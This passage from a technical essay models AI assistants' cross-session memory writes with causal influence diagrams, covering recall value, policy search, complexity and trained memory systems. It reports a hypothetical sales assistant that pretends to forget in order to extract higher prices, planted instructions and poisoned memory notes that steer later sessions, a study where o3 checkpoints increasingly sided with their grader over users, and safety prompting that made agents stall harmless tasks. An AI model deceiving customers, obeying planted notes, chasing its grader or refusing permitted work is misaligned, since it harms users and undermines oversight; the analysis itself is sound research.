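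Later research has made progress on a related question, using decision trees, which list every possible sequence of events, instead of graphs. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) measures how much an agent would gain from perfect recall. It shows that the gain can be unbounded in general and relates it to features such as the structure of the chance events. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides et al., 2026) defines the value of recall as a ratio and takes its largest value over all non-negative payoffs, so a modeler can bound the harm from forgetting before knowing what later sessions will be scored on.

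For two sessions and one binary fact, the largest ratio is 2. An agent with imperfect recall can always plan for whichever value of F contributes more, and so get at least half of what it would get with perfect recall. It gets exactly half if, for example, writing any note forfeits the whole payoff, so session 2 has to guess. In general, the ratio depends on which good outcomes conflict, meaning that they require different choices in situations the agent can't tell apart. The 2026 paper expresses the ratio through a form of graph coloring in which conflicting outcomes can't share a color. The ratio need not be a whole number. For example, it is 2.5 for a ring of five outcomes in which each conflicts with its two neighbors.

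Computing this ratio is harder than the problems standard logic solvers handle. Its decision version is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, even without absent-mindedness. These results don't show which observations can be ruled out from a graph alone, because a tree includes the probabilities of all chance events.

### When reading is a decision

So far, session 2 has read the store automatically. But some assistants choose which notes to open, as Claude Code does with its separate note files. The modeler can represent this choice by adding a decision L2, whether to look. The loaded text C2 then equals M1 if session 2 looks and is blank otherwise. Suppose looking lowers session 2's score by c.

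If session 1 encodes F, looking raises session 2's expected score from 0.5 to 1 − c, so session 2 should look whenever c is below 0.5. If we choose both sessions' rules together, the best total with notes is 0.9 − c, and using the store is worthwhile only if c is below 0.4. When c = 0.45, the best joint plan is for session 1 to write nothing and session 2 not to look. But if session 1's rule is to leave accurate notes, session 2 should still open them.

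An index can also make opening the file unnecessary. If session 1 creates a file about the payment tests only when they are unreliable, session 2 can tell whether they are unreliable by checking whether the file's title is in the index. The response incentive is then on the index, and a modeler who drew only the file would miss it.

With one agent, the option to look at what was written can't reduce the best expected utility, because the agent can ignore what it reads. Berker and colleagues (2026) note that this can fail in games, where a player with better recall may end up worse off. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study players who can choose to forget and whose choice is visible to the other players. They argue that language model agents could do this by dividing their work among separate contexts and using secure hardware to enforce the deletion.

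In one of their examples, a seller meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount each day, and the seller knows only that this amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who remembers the first day charges 0.3, then doubles the price if the customer bought. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if the product is worth at least 0.6 to them, so the seller earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A seller who forgets charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 over the two days, because the customer has no reason to turn down a price below what the product is worth to them.

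A sales assistant with a store of past purchases could be in the same position, but the customer must be able to verify that it forgets. If the assistant only pretended to forget, it could charge 0.5 on the first day and offer 0.25 on the second to a customer who had refused. That would raise its average earnings to 0.5625 for as long as customers believed it. Customers who suspected that it remembered would again refuse on the first day, hoping for a lower price.

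## Calculating incentives over a long run of sessions

A memory store may serve hundreds of sessions, and a warning about the payment tests can help every session that has to decide whether to skip them. A note that isn't worth writing for session 2 alone may therefore be worth writing for the whole run. We can see when this happens by extending the running example to many later sessions that all need F.

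Suppose each later session follows the note with probability q and otherwise flips a fair coin. The note is always there when session 2 starts, and it survives each further session with probability r. Session 1 weights session 2's score by g, session 3's by g², and so on.

When F = 1, writing a 1 instead of a 0 raises session 2's expected score by q, session 3's by qr and session 4's by qr². With the weights included, these gains are gq, g²qr and g³qr². Each is gr times the one before, so the gains from n later sessions add up to

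gq × (1 − (gr)ⁿ) / (1 − gr).

If gr is below 1, the term (gr)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. In an endless run, session 1 should therefore write the warning if

gq / (1 − gr) > s.

With r = 0, this is the two-session threshold from earlier, gq > s. The table uses g = 0.9, q = 0.1, r = 0.8 and s = 0.2.

| Later sessions | Value of the warning | Worth writing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | No |
| 2 | 0.155 | No |
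| 3 | 0.201 | Yes |
| Endless | 0.321 | Yes |

The control incentive on M1 is present in every row because it exists whenever gq is above zero. Adding sessions strengthens it, and the third session makes it strong enough to change what session 1 writes.

Small changes to the memory system can reverse the result. If q falls from 0.1 to 0.06, perhaps because a new retriever finds the note less often, the warning is worth only 0.193 even in an endless run.

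The formula also assumes that F never changes. Suppose that before each later session there is a 20 percent chance that new code redraws whether the tests are reliable, with even odds. An old warning is then right less often, and its benefit shrinks by a further factor of 0.8 per session, which has the same effect as lowering g from 0.9 to 0.72. The warning is worth 0.170 in an endless run, so session 1 should leave it out.

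### When keeping the note is a decision

So far, chance has determined whether the note survives. Suppose instead that each later session tidies the store before it ends. Trying to keep the warning lowers that session's score by c and succeeds with probability 0.8.

As before, a session that maximizes only its own score will drop the warning if c is above zero. If all the later sessions do this, the warning reaches only session 2. It is then worth 0.09, and session 1 has no reason to write it, even if session 1 optimizes for the whole run.

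One session that doesn't count later scores the way session 1 does is enough to stop the warning from being passed on. Let c be 0.0005, and suppose there is only one such session. If it is session 4, the warning can still help sessions 2, 3 and 4, which is just enough to make it worth writing. If it is session 3, the warning can help only sessions 2 and 3 and isn't worth writing. The graph has the same arrows in both cases, so the modeler has to work out what each session in between gains by passing the warning on.

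If every session counts later scores, the chain holds as long as c is small. Each session that has the note now gains q − c instead of q, so in an endless run the warning is worth

g(q − c) / (1 − gr).

This is 0.257 when c = 0.02, and session 1 writes the warning. When c rises to 0.05, the value falls to 0.161 and session 1 doesn't write it. But a later session that found a warning in the store would still keep it, because keeping it is worth 0.8 × 0.161 = 0.129 to that session, more than the 0.05 it loses.

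Developers can avoid the problem by making the system carry each note over automatically unless someone deletes it. If deleting a note takes effort, a session that optimizes only its own score won't delete it.

### Listing every policy

In the two-session example, each session has four deterministic rules, which makes 16 joint policies. With s = 0.2, two of the policies have an expected total of 0.9, four have 0.5, four have 0.4, four have 0.3 and two have −0.1.

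Checking deterministic policies is enough to find the best total, because the agent isn't absent-minded. Showing that an incentive is A-optimal may also require checking randomized policies, since some of those may be optimal too and the incentive has to be present under them as well.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations a session might observe. A deterministic rule picks one option for each situation, so the number of rules is the number of options raised to the power of the number of situations. Suppose the store holds three bits, and a session reads it, observes one more bit and then rewrites the store. There are 8 × 2 = 16 situations and 8 possible contents to write, so the write has 8¹⁶ deterministic rules, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. A computer checking a million rules per second would need about nine years to check them all. In an example from *Solving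 Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, a decision with ten options and four observations, each with three possible values, has 10⁸¹ rules.

### Improving one rule at a time

If all the other rules are fixed, finding the best write is easy. We can choose the best contents separately for each of the 16 situations, which means comparing only 16 × 8 = 128 expected totals. Lauritzen and Nilsson built a method on this fact, which they call *single policy updating*:

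1. Start with any policy, possibly a random one.
2. Pick a decision and discard its rule.
3. For each situation that can arise there, choose the option with the highest expected total, given the rules everywhere else.
4. Do the same for every other decision, and repeat the whole round until the total stops rising.

In their pig-breeding example, the breeder without records starts by choosing at random each month whether to treat, for an expected value of 644 kroner. Updating the third month's rule raises this to 667, then updating the second month's raises it to 690 and the first month's to 727. A second round of updates changes nothing. The problem has only 64 deterministic policies, and checking them all confirms that 727 is the best possible value.

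The total never falls during this process, but it can stop rising before it reaches its maximum. In the running example, four of the 16 policies can't be improved by changing a single rule. Two of them are the codes worth 0.9, and the other two are versions of the no-communication equilibrium, worth 0.5.

The starting point and the order of updates affect where the method stops. Lauritzen and Nilsson say that a random start is typically best. In the running example, an uneven random start works better than fair coin flips, which can again lead to 0.5. Suppose we draw two numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 as session 2's probabilities of skipping the tests, and update session 1 first. Session 1 adopts a code only if the two probabilities differ by more than 0.2, which happens 64 percent of the time. Otherwise it writes nothing, and after that no change to session 2's rule raises the total.

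If we instead draw session 1's probabilities at random and update session 2 first, the method practically always reaches 0.9. If session 1 writes a 1 more often for one value of F than for the other, session 2 has a reason to decode the note, and session 1 then has a reason to write it clearly. In a larger model, where nobody knows which update order will work, the modeler can try many random starts and keep the best result.

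Lauritzen and Nilsson describe a shortcut for endless runs in which the agent sees the full current state and faces the same problem at every step. The best new rule for the first decision is then the best new rule for all the others, so one calculation updates them all. The choice to keep or drop a note meets these conditions if each session can see that an accurate warning is in the store. Suppose c = 0.02 and every session's initial rule is to drop the note. Keeping it once would add 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072 to the later scores, which is more than 0.02, so the first update switches every session to keeping it, and a second update changes nothing.

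### What PyCID can calculate

Software can do much of this work. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes the Python library mentioned earlier. The user lists the arrows, marks the decision and utility nodes, and then supplies the options and probabilities.

Several of its functions accept diagrams with more than one decision:

- `solve` looks for an optimal policy for a single agent.
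- `expected_utility` calculates the result of a given policy, with optional observations and interventions.
- `get_ne` finds Nash equilibria when the decisions belong to separate agents, and its "enumpure" option lists the deterministic ones.
- `get_spe` finds the subgame perfect equilibria.
- `RelevanceGraph` draws which decision rules rely on which others, and so shows whether the decisions can be solved one after another.

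If the two sessions share a utility, the deterministic equilibria are the four policies that survived each of the single changes above. Requiring subgame perfection doesn't remove the two bad ones. It is more useful when the second agent sees everything relevant that the first one did. In the library's example of two taxis choosing between hotels, the second taxi sees where the first one stops, and only one of the three deterministic equilibria is subgame perfect.

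The functions that test for control and response incentives work only on diagrams with a single decision. Fox and colleagues listed incentives in multi-decision diagrams as a likely extension, but the Causal Incentives project's current package page, *PyCID*, still describes the incentive analysis as single-decision. The user can therefore test W1 by entering A2 as a chance node.

These graphical tests can't confirm that an incentive is present under a given policy, but in the running example the user can check for one with `expected_utility`. The user enters session 2's rule, sets the observations to F = 1 and W1 = 1, and compares the ordinary total with the total under an intervention that sets M1 to 0. This reproduces the earlier figures of 0.8 and −0.2, because M1 has no randomness of its own. If chance affected what the store held, the user might need the full structural model.

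Another Python library, pyAgrum, handles limited-memory diagrams. According to its *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS*, the same type of diagram can represent problems with or without the no-forgetting assumption, and the choice of solver determines whether the assumption applies.

### How hard the calculation gets

The difficulty of the calculation depends partly on the graph's *treewidth*, which measures how far it is from being a tree. A long run of sessions linked by a small store usually has a low treewidth. Calculating the expected total for a *given* policy is then fast, even for hundreds of sessions.

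Choosing the policy is much harder. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* proves that deciding whether any policy exceeds a given expected utility is NP-complete, even if the treewidth is two and no variable has more than three values. The proof uses a graph like that of a series of sessions that each edit a three-valued store without seeing its contents or each other's edits.

If every player can see the urn before moving, nothing about the past matters except the current number of balls, so we can solve the last move first and work backwards. This doesn't help when the store carries messages about a hidden fact, because the right response to a message then depends on how earlier sessions encoded the fact.

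When the store is small enough that both the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits, an efficient method can get as close to the best total as the modeler likes. If the number of values can grow, as it does when the store holds text, no efficient method can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best total unless P = NP.

Worst-case results also don't rule out success on typical problems. The paper's exact algorithm builds policies piece by piece and discards any piece that another one beats in every respect. It solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ policies.

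The problem can be hard even in a short run. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan remains NP-hard without absent-mindedness, even for decision trees only three steps deep with three options at each decision. The running example is also three steps deep (F, the write and session 2's choice), but the hard cases are hard because they have many possible observations.

Separate agents make the calculation harder. The table gives results that Fox and colleagues proved in their paper on imperfect recall. NP^PP contains problems that would be in NP if one could calculate probabilities in a complicated network in a single step. The "co" versions are the same problems with "yes" and "no" swapped. NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check.

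| Question | In general | With low treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Can one agent exceed a given utility if the others' rules are fixed? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is a given set of policies a Nash equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does an equilibrium exist if agents randomize separately at each decision? | NEXPTIME-hard | No separate result |

The first question becomes manageable if the agent also has only a few decisions, each with few observations. For a long run of sessions, this is a reason to measure how the later sessions behave and treat them as a fixed environment. The memory write being examined is then the only decision left, and the calculation is fast if the treewidth is low.

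### Letting a language model draft the diagram

A language model can do some of the work of drawing the diagram. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a model build a causal influence diagram of its task by calling PyCID functions that add nodes and arrows. The system then added a text version of the diagram to the agent's prompt, with an instruction to use it when reasoning about the consequences of the agent's actions. After each step, the model could revise the diagram to include anything new.

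The researchers tested the method on three sets of risky or harmful tasks: controlling a phone, running code, and carrying out harmful requests with simulated tools. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it raised refusal rates by 54, 16 and 13 percentage points respectively over existing safety prompts, but about tripled the cost of each action. On harmless phone tasks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14 percent fewer than with the other prompts, mostly because they asked for consent before reading text messages. In the code tests, GPT-4o still ran harmful code successfully in 42 percent of cases.

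Revising the diagram accounted for most of the gain on phone tasks. Without revision, the refusal rate fell from 80 to 37 percent, because many risks appeared only once the agent had opened a message or an app. In the other two tests, where the risk was usually visible from the start, revision made a difference of less than two points. Since the revisions used extra calls to the model, some of the benefit may have come from the additional reasoning rather than the causal structure.

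These results measure refusals, not whether the diagrams were correct. An automatic check looked for structural faults such as cycles and disconnected parts. It would catch a memory node that forms a loop with the sessions, but not an arrow from F to A2 that represents session 2 as knowing something it doesn't. Hahm and colleagues also found that two of the models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B, sometimes added incorrect nodes after reading malicious instructions planted in a message or post. A model that drafts its diagram from a memory store could make the same mistake if someone had planted such instructions in a note.

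## Checking the diagram against a real memory system

A diagram can pass every structural check and still have the wrong utility. Whether a memory write serves one session's score or several, and whether later sessions adapt to it, depends on what training rewarded, which can't be determined from the notes or the task description. But several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe their memory systems' training in enough detail to choose a diagram.

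### A trained writer and a frozen reader

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) divides the work between two language models. The Memory Manager receives each new piece of information from a long conversation and adds, updates or deletes a memory entry, or does nothing. The Answer Agent later receives a question and 60 entries found by a search, picks out the relevant ones and answers.

The researchers freeze the Answer Agent while they train the manager. For each training example, GPT-4o-mini builds a memory from the preceding turns of the conversation. The manager then changes this memory, and the Answer Agent answers a question related to the new information. The manager receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise.

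The matching diagram has one decision, the write W. The path W → M → C → A → U runs from the write through the memory, the retrieved entries and the answer to the score. A is a chance node because the Answer Agent's rule is fixed. W has information links from the new information and from related entries already in the memory, but not from the question. The utility is spanning because a write is rewarded only after a later answer. The reader is a fixed environment. There is no penalty for writing, so s = 0.

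In one test conversation, a user mentioned adopting a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained manager treated this as a contradiction and deleted the memory of Buddy. The trained one merged both facts into one entry, so the Answer Agent could say that the user has two dogs.

After training on only 152 questions, the system scored 62.74 on a benchmark of long conversations, as judged by another language model. The strongest earlier system scored 45.68 with the same underlying model. The researchers also trained the Answer Agent, this time with the manager frozen, so the gain can't be credited to better writing alone. That training added 15.76 points when GPT-4o-mini managed the memory, but only 5.05 with a weaker manager. We'd expect this pattern from the product (a − b)(r1 − r0) in the formula for session 2's score, because careful reading raises the score more when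 the notes are more informative.

Yan and colleagues suggest that the two models can adapt to each other over alternating phases of training. The fixed-environment reading is right for one phase of the manager's training. Over many phases, the procedure resembles single policy updating and, like it, could stop at a pair of rules that neither model can improve alone.

### Many writes with partly shared scores

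Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, also keep the reader fixed, but they train a whole sequence of writes. Their model reads a series of conversations and can insert, update or delete entries after each one. At the end, a fixed search method and a frozen model answer questions from the final memory. The reward for the write at step t is

r_t = r1 + r2,t + βr3 + γr4,t.

Here r1 measures how well the frozen model answers the questions, and r3 is 1 minus the ratio of the memory's length to the conversations' length. Both depend on the final memory and are the same for every write. The other two terms are specific to each step. r2,t is the share of the step's memory operations that ran without error, and r4,t is the share that another language model judged valid. The developer chooses the weights β and γ.

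The utility is therefore only partly spanning. Suppose a badly organized entry makes a later update more likely to fail. The failure lowers r2 at the later step, but the reward for the write that created the entry falls only if the final memory also gets worse. The diagram for the write at step t should have r1, r2,t, r3 and r4,t as utility nodes, and the r2 and r4 of other steps as chance nodes. A single-agent diagram with every term as a utility node would be wrong, because the agent would then count the later r2 when choosing the earlier write.

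The length term r3 takes the place of the writing penalty s. One model makes all the writes and learns from the shared terms, so the same-agent interpretation fits the writes for those terms. The reader remains a fixed part of the environment.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on sequences of at most 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and it performed well on sequences of more than 400,000. Because no training reward depended on a sequence that long, the diagram explains only why training favored useful notes at the shorter length. Their usefulness at the longer length depends on how the learned behavior generalizes.

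### One model that writes and reads

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the same model writes the memory and answers from it. The model reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens, each in a separate context that also contains the question and a memory of up to 1,024 tokens. After each chunk, it writes a new memory that replaces the old one. It then answers in a final context that contains only the question and the memory.

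A program checks the answer against the correct one. The training method subtracts the average reward of several attempts at the same question from each attempt's reward, then applies the result equally to every context in that attempt. A memory write in the first context therefore gets the same credit as the final answer, with no discount for delay.

The final score is a spanning utility under the same-agent reading. Each write has information links from the question, the current chunk and the previous memory. Every write replaces the whole memory, but later contexts have a reason to copy useful facts forward because their utility is the same final score. The writes can share one rule node, but the answer needs its own because it has a different prompt.

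The 7-billion-parameter version answered 81.25 percent of questions correctly for documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.88 percent for documents of 3.5 million tokens. The underlying model, without the memory procedure, scored 52.34 percent at 7,000 tokens and 1.56 percent at 896,000. The comparison shows the combined benefit of the procedure and the training, but not how much each contributes.

### Credit for notes that a later session used

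When hundreds of writes precede a question, most of them are irrelevant to it. *Mem-T* (2026) therefore works backwards from successful answers, crediting each write whose entry was on the path to one, and then trains the model to imitate the best-ranked writes.

A note can be on the path to a decision without changing it. Suppose session 2 loads session 1's note, but can see for itself whether the payment tests are reliable and always chooses correctly. If session 1 receives a reward of 1 when its note is loaded before a correct choice, writing the note brings it a net 0.8, although session 2 would have done just as well without the note. The diagram for this reward needs an arrow from the loaded text C2 to the writer's utility. The writer then has a control incentive on C2 but none on A2.

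*MemHarness* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train the reader, a model that chooses whether to use a stored memory unchanged, adapt it or reject it. If the memories come from a process that this training doesn't alter, writing a memory is a chance node and the reader's choice is a decision node. In a set of simulated household tasks, the trained model rejected 0.6 percent of memories that matched the situation and 6.4 percent after a small factual edit. In a simulated shop, the rates were 72.1 and 78.8 percent. A reader's measured responsiveness in one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

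### An assistant that learned to write elsewhere

Hu and colleagues note that a language model that seems to decide for itself what to store may only be following a prompt, without having learned to manage memory. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, that can update their own memory files, for example when a user asks them to record something.

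Suppose a developer trained the billing assistant on single coding tasks and only afterwards gave it a memory file, with a prompt asking it to record useful facts. No later session's score affected how it writes, so in a diagram of its training, W1 is a chance node, and it makes no sense to ask which incentive training gave the write. The assistant may still leave excellent notes, because it learned from human writing what a useful note looks like.

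Evidence that notes influence later sessions doesn't change this. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) got assistants to store rules from outside documents, then removed the documents and started new sessions. Depending on the assistant and its underlying model, the new session followed the stored rule in 59 to 76 percent of eligible cases. This supports the arrows from M1 to C2 and from C2 to A2, but it doesn't show whether any writer chose its notes for their effect on A2.

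### Would the writing have adapted?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a causal test for which variables are decisions. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses between left and right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse had time to learn this, it would go left instead. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

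The test changes a mechanism, not just one outcome, and makes the change early enough for the system to learn about it. Kenton and colleagues hold all the mechanisms fixed except two, vary one and see whether the other responds. D is a decision with utility U if two conditions hold:

- The rule at D responds to a change in how U works, even if nothing else depends on U.
- The rule at D no longer responds once D has no effect on anything.

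To apply the test to the running example, we fix session 2's rule as "follow the note", change one mechanism and repeat the original training of session 1. The table shows what session 1 then writes, assuming that training finds the best rule. Writing a 1 lowers U1 by 0.2, except in the last row.

| Change before training | Trained on U1 + U2 | Trained on U1 alone | Writing not trained |
|---|---|---|---|
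| None | 1 only if F = 1 | Always 0 | Some habit |
| The store flips every note | 1 only if F = 0 | Always 0 | Same habit |
| The store always holds 0 | Always 0 | Always 0 | Same habit |
| U2 rewards the wrong choice | 1 only if F = 0 | Always 0 | Same habit |
| Writing a 1 adds 1.2 to U1 | Always 1 | Always 1 | Same habit |

A writer trained on U1 + U2 responds to changes in both scores, so W1 is a decision and both scores are its utilities. It also responds to changes in the store, but it wouldn't if session 2 ignored the store, so M1 is only a means to a higher score. A writer trained on U1 alone responds only when the effect of writing on U1 changes, so W1 is still a decision, but U2 isn't one of its utilities. If the writing doesn't respond to any of the changes, W1 is a chance node.

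The result depends on whether the process that created the system counts as part of it. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. For the same reason, they count a reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. If the billing assistant's developer rewrites the memory prompt whenever notes mislead a later session, the assistant's note-writing adapts to later outcomes through the developer, even though no training rewards it.

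A language model may also adapt without retraining if someone tells it about a change. For example, an engineer could tell the billing assistant that the memory store will erase everything tonight. If the assistant stops leaving notes, its writing already depends on the effect it expects the notes to have. If it continues, it may be writing out of habit or may not believe the engineer.

### What the test can miss

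The test doesn't distinguish one agent from several that share a utility. When Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a robot that helps a person and shares the person's utility, it assigns all the decisions to one agent. It would do the same with W1 and A2 if both served U1 + U2. Kenton and colleagues suggest that sufficient recall might help tell agents apart, but that doesn't help in the running example, where the two decision rules rely on each other whether there is one agent or two. The training procedure is a better guide. MemAgent trains one set of weights for both writing and answering, while Memory-R1 trains its models one at a time.

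The method can also miss a decision that helps its agent only because other agents adapt to that agent's rule. In one of the paper's examples, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility. The method classifies the first agent's decision as a chance node, even though the first agent's rule can affect its own utility if the second agent adapts to it. Selection among whole rules raises a similar problem, since an assistant may benefit from writing notes only because its other sessions follow the same rule.

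Kenton and colleagues also say that the graphical tests can be trusted only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to another mechanism. Their example is the content recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones. If the developers fit the prediction model to past clicks, a change in how users react to posts will change the predictions, and the recommender will adapt to them. The ordinary graph has no path from the user's new opinions to the score, but the recommender still learns to exploit the way posts change opinions.

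A rater that scores notes before session 2 starts can create the same problem. Suppose the rater is a model that the developer refits each month, using records of which notes led to correct choices. If session 2 begins to reverse its notes, next month's rater will score reversed notes higher, and session 1 will learn to write them. Session 1 has no control incentive on A2 under any one month's rater, but its writing still adapts to session 2 over several months.

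### One writer, two diagrams

The Q-learning program that Carey discusses shows how far a verdict can depend on where the modeler draws the boundary of the agent. A version with notes makes the disagreement concrete. Suppose the billing assistant has two parts. A critic learns to estimate the total U1 + U2 for each possible write, and a writer picks the write with the highest estimate. If session 2 follows the notes, the critic's estimates will be:

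| F | Estimate for writing 1 | Estimate for writing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 1 |

One diagram treats the writer and critic as a single agent with utility U1 + U2. The write affects this utility through the store, so there is a control incentive on M1. The other diagram treats only the writer as the agent, with the critic's estimate as its utility. The estimate depends on F and the write but not on what the store later holds, so there is no control incentive on M1. Both diagrams describe the same program, which leaves a warning exactly when the tests are unreliable.

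Adding the critic as a second agent doesn't remove the disagreement. Carey notes that the same variables would still pass the test for a control incentive if the diagram included the estimate as a decision made to minimize its own prediction error. Kenton and colleagues studied a similar system, in which an actor follows a critic's advice, and using their method, they identified two agents with different utilities. They conclude that the single-agent definition doesn't apply to this diagram, and that nobody has yet defined an incentive for the two agents' joint influence. Merging the two into one agent produces the expected control incentive. Everitt, Fox and colleagues likewise say that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control its environment, although it doesn't meet the definition.

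The adaptation test helps the modeler choose between the diagrams for a given purpose. If the store began to flip notes and training continued, the critic would revise its estimates and the writer would change its notes. The modeler should therefore treat both parts as one agent when predicting the result of further training. If the critic will never change again, the diagram of the writer alone correctly predicts that its notes won't adapt.

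But the test's result depends on which variables the model includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method finds an agent in a model with separate mechanism nodes but none in essentially the same model without them. It instead measures goal-directedness on a continuous scale, by how well one can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a certain utility. Carey also thinks that how the result depends on the choice of variables needs more research.

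The statement "this assistant has no incentive to control its memory" is incomplete unless it specifies the agent, its utility and the parts of the system that stay fixed.

### Trained systems are not optimal

The definitions of incentives assume that a system is good at raising its score. Real memory systems fall well short of the best possible policy. For example, MemAgent's 7-billion-parameter version gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong on its longest documents. An analyst can use the pre-optimal notions, which cover every policy, or measure the later sessions' actual rules and work out the best memory write given those rules.

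A trained model might also pursue something other than its reward. Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They gave each version the belief that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The versions increasingly sided with the grader as the run progressed.

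This result is a reason to make the utility node represent what the grader rewards rather than what the developer hopes to encourage, especially after long reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that a model always pursues what its grader rewards, and the experiment didn't involve a memory store.

Yan and colleagues found that the choice of grader affects a memory system too. When they rewarded the Answer Agent for a judge's approval instead of an exact match, the judge's score rose from 57.54 to 63.58, but the answers became longer. When asked whether two people had studied together, the version trained on exact match answered "Yes", while the version trained on the judge's approval added an explanation. A utility node labeled "correct answer" would not distinguish between these two rewards.

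### Measuring strength where the graph cannot

A graph shows only whether an incentive is possible. Carey adds that an incentive's strength can be hard to measure even with plenty of data, because measuring it requires comparing what happened with something that could not also have happened in the same case.

When the reader is frozen software, however, one can run it on two different notes and compare the scores. Memory-R1's more successful training method already does something similar. It samples several writes for the same situation, lets the Answer Agent respond to each resulting memory and converts the rewards into training signals:

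A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose only one of four writes leads to a correct answer, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful write gets a signal of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If the Answer Agent would answer correctly after any of the four, the rewards are equal and this comparison gives no reason to prefer any of them. The write affects the reward only through the memory, so the differences in reward reflect the effect described in the definition of a control incentive.

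The size of the signal is a poor measure of the incentive's strength, though. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, two writes with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get signals of −1 and 1, just as they would with rewards of 0 and 1. This hardly matters for Memory-R1, where every reward is 0 or 1, but Mem-α uses nearly the same formula with rewards that can differ by small amounts. MemAgent doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its signals still reflect how much the rewards differ. The same weak incentive can therefore affect training much more in one system than in another.

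### When the structure is not fixed

A causal influence diagram also requires a fixed set of variables and arrows. Carey acknowledges that some situations don't fit one graph and are better represented as a tree of possible events. A memory write can create such a situation. For example, session 1 might leave a request for a follow-up session that would otherwise never happen, or create a file that a later session may or may not open.

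A modeler can often keep a single graph by including every session and file that might exist and giving each node an extra value for "absent". This becomes impractical if a session can create any number of files. A tree may then be clearer, although it requires more numbers.

### Signs of a wrong diagram

Some modeling mistakes become visible only when the system changes or its behavior departs from the prediction:

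- **The notes change when only later sessions' scores change.** If the diagram gives the write a session-only utility, a route from those scores to the write's training is missing. It might be a late rating, or selection among several versions of the assistant.
- **The notes help one reader much more than another that is equally capable.** The writer may have fitted its notes to the reader used in training. A chance node for an average reader will then give the wrong incentive, and the diagram needs the rule of the actual reader.
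- **Notes persist although the diagram predicts that training should remove them.** Writing may carry no penalty, a rater may be rewarding the notes themselves, or training may never have affected the writing at all.
- **The rater's standards change after later sessions start reading differently.** The rater is adapting to those sessions, so a graph that treats its scores as fixed can't rule out that the writing will adapt to them too.
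- **Splitting one component into two reverses the verdict.** The modeler should repeat the adaptation test on the whole system, including whatever part learns from the later scores.
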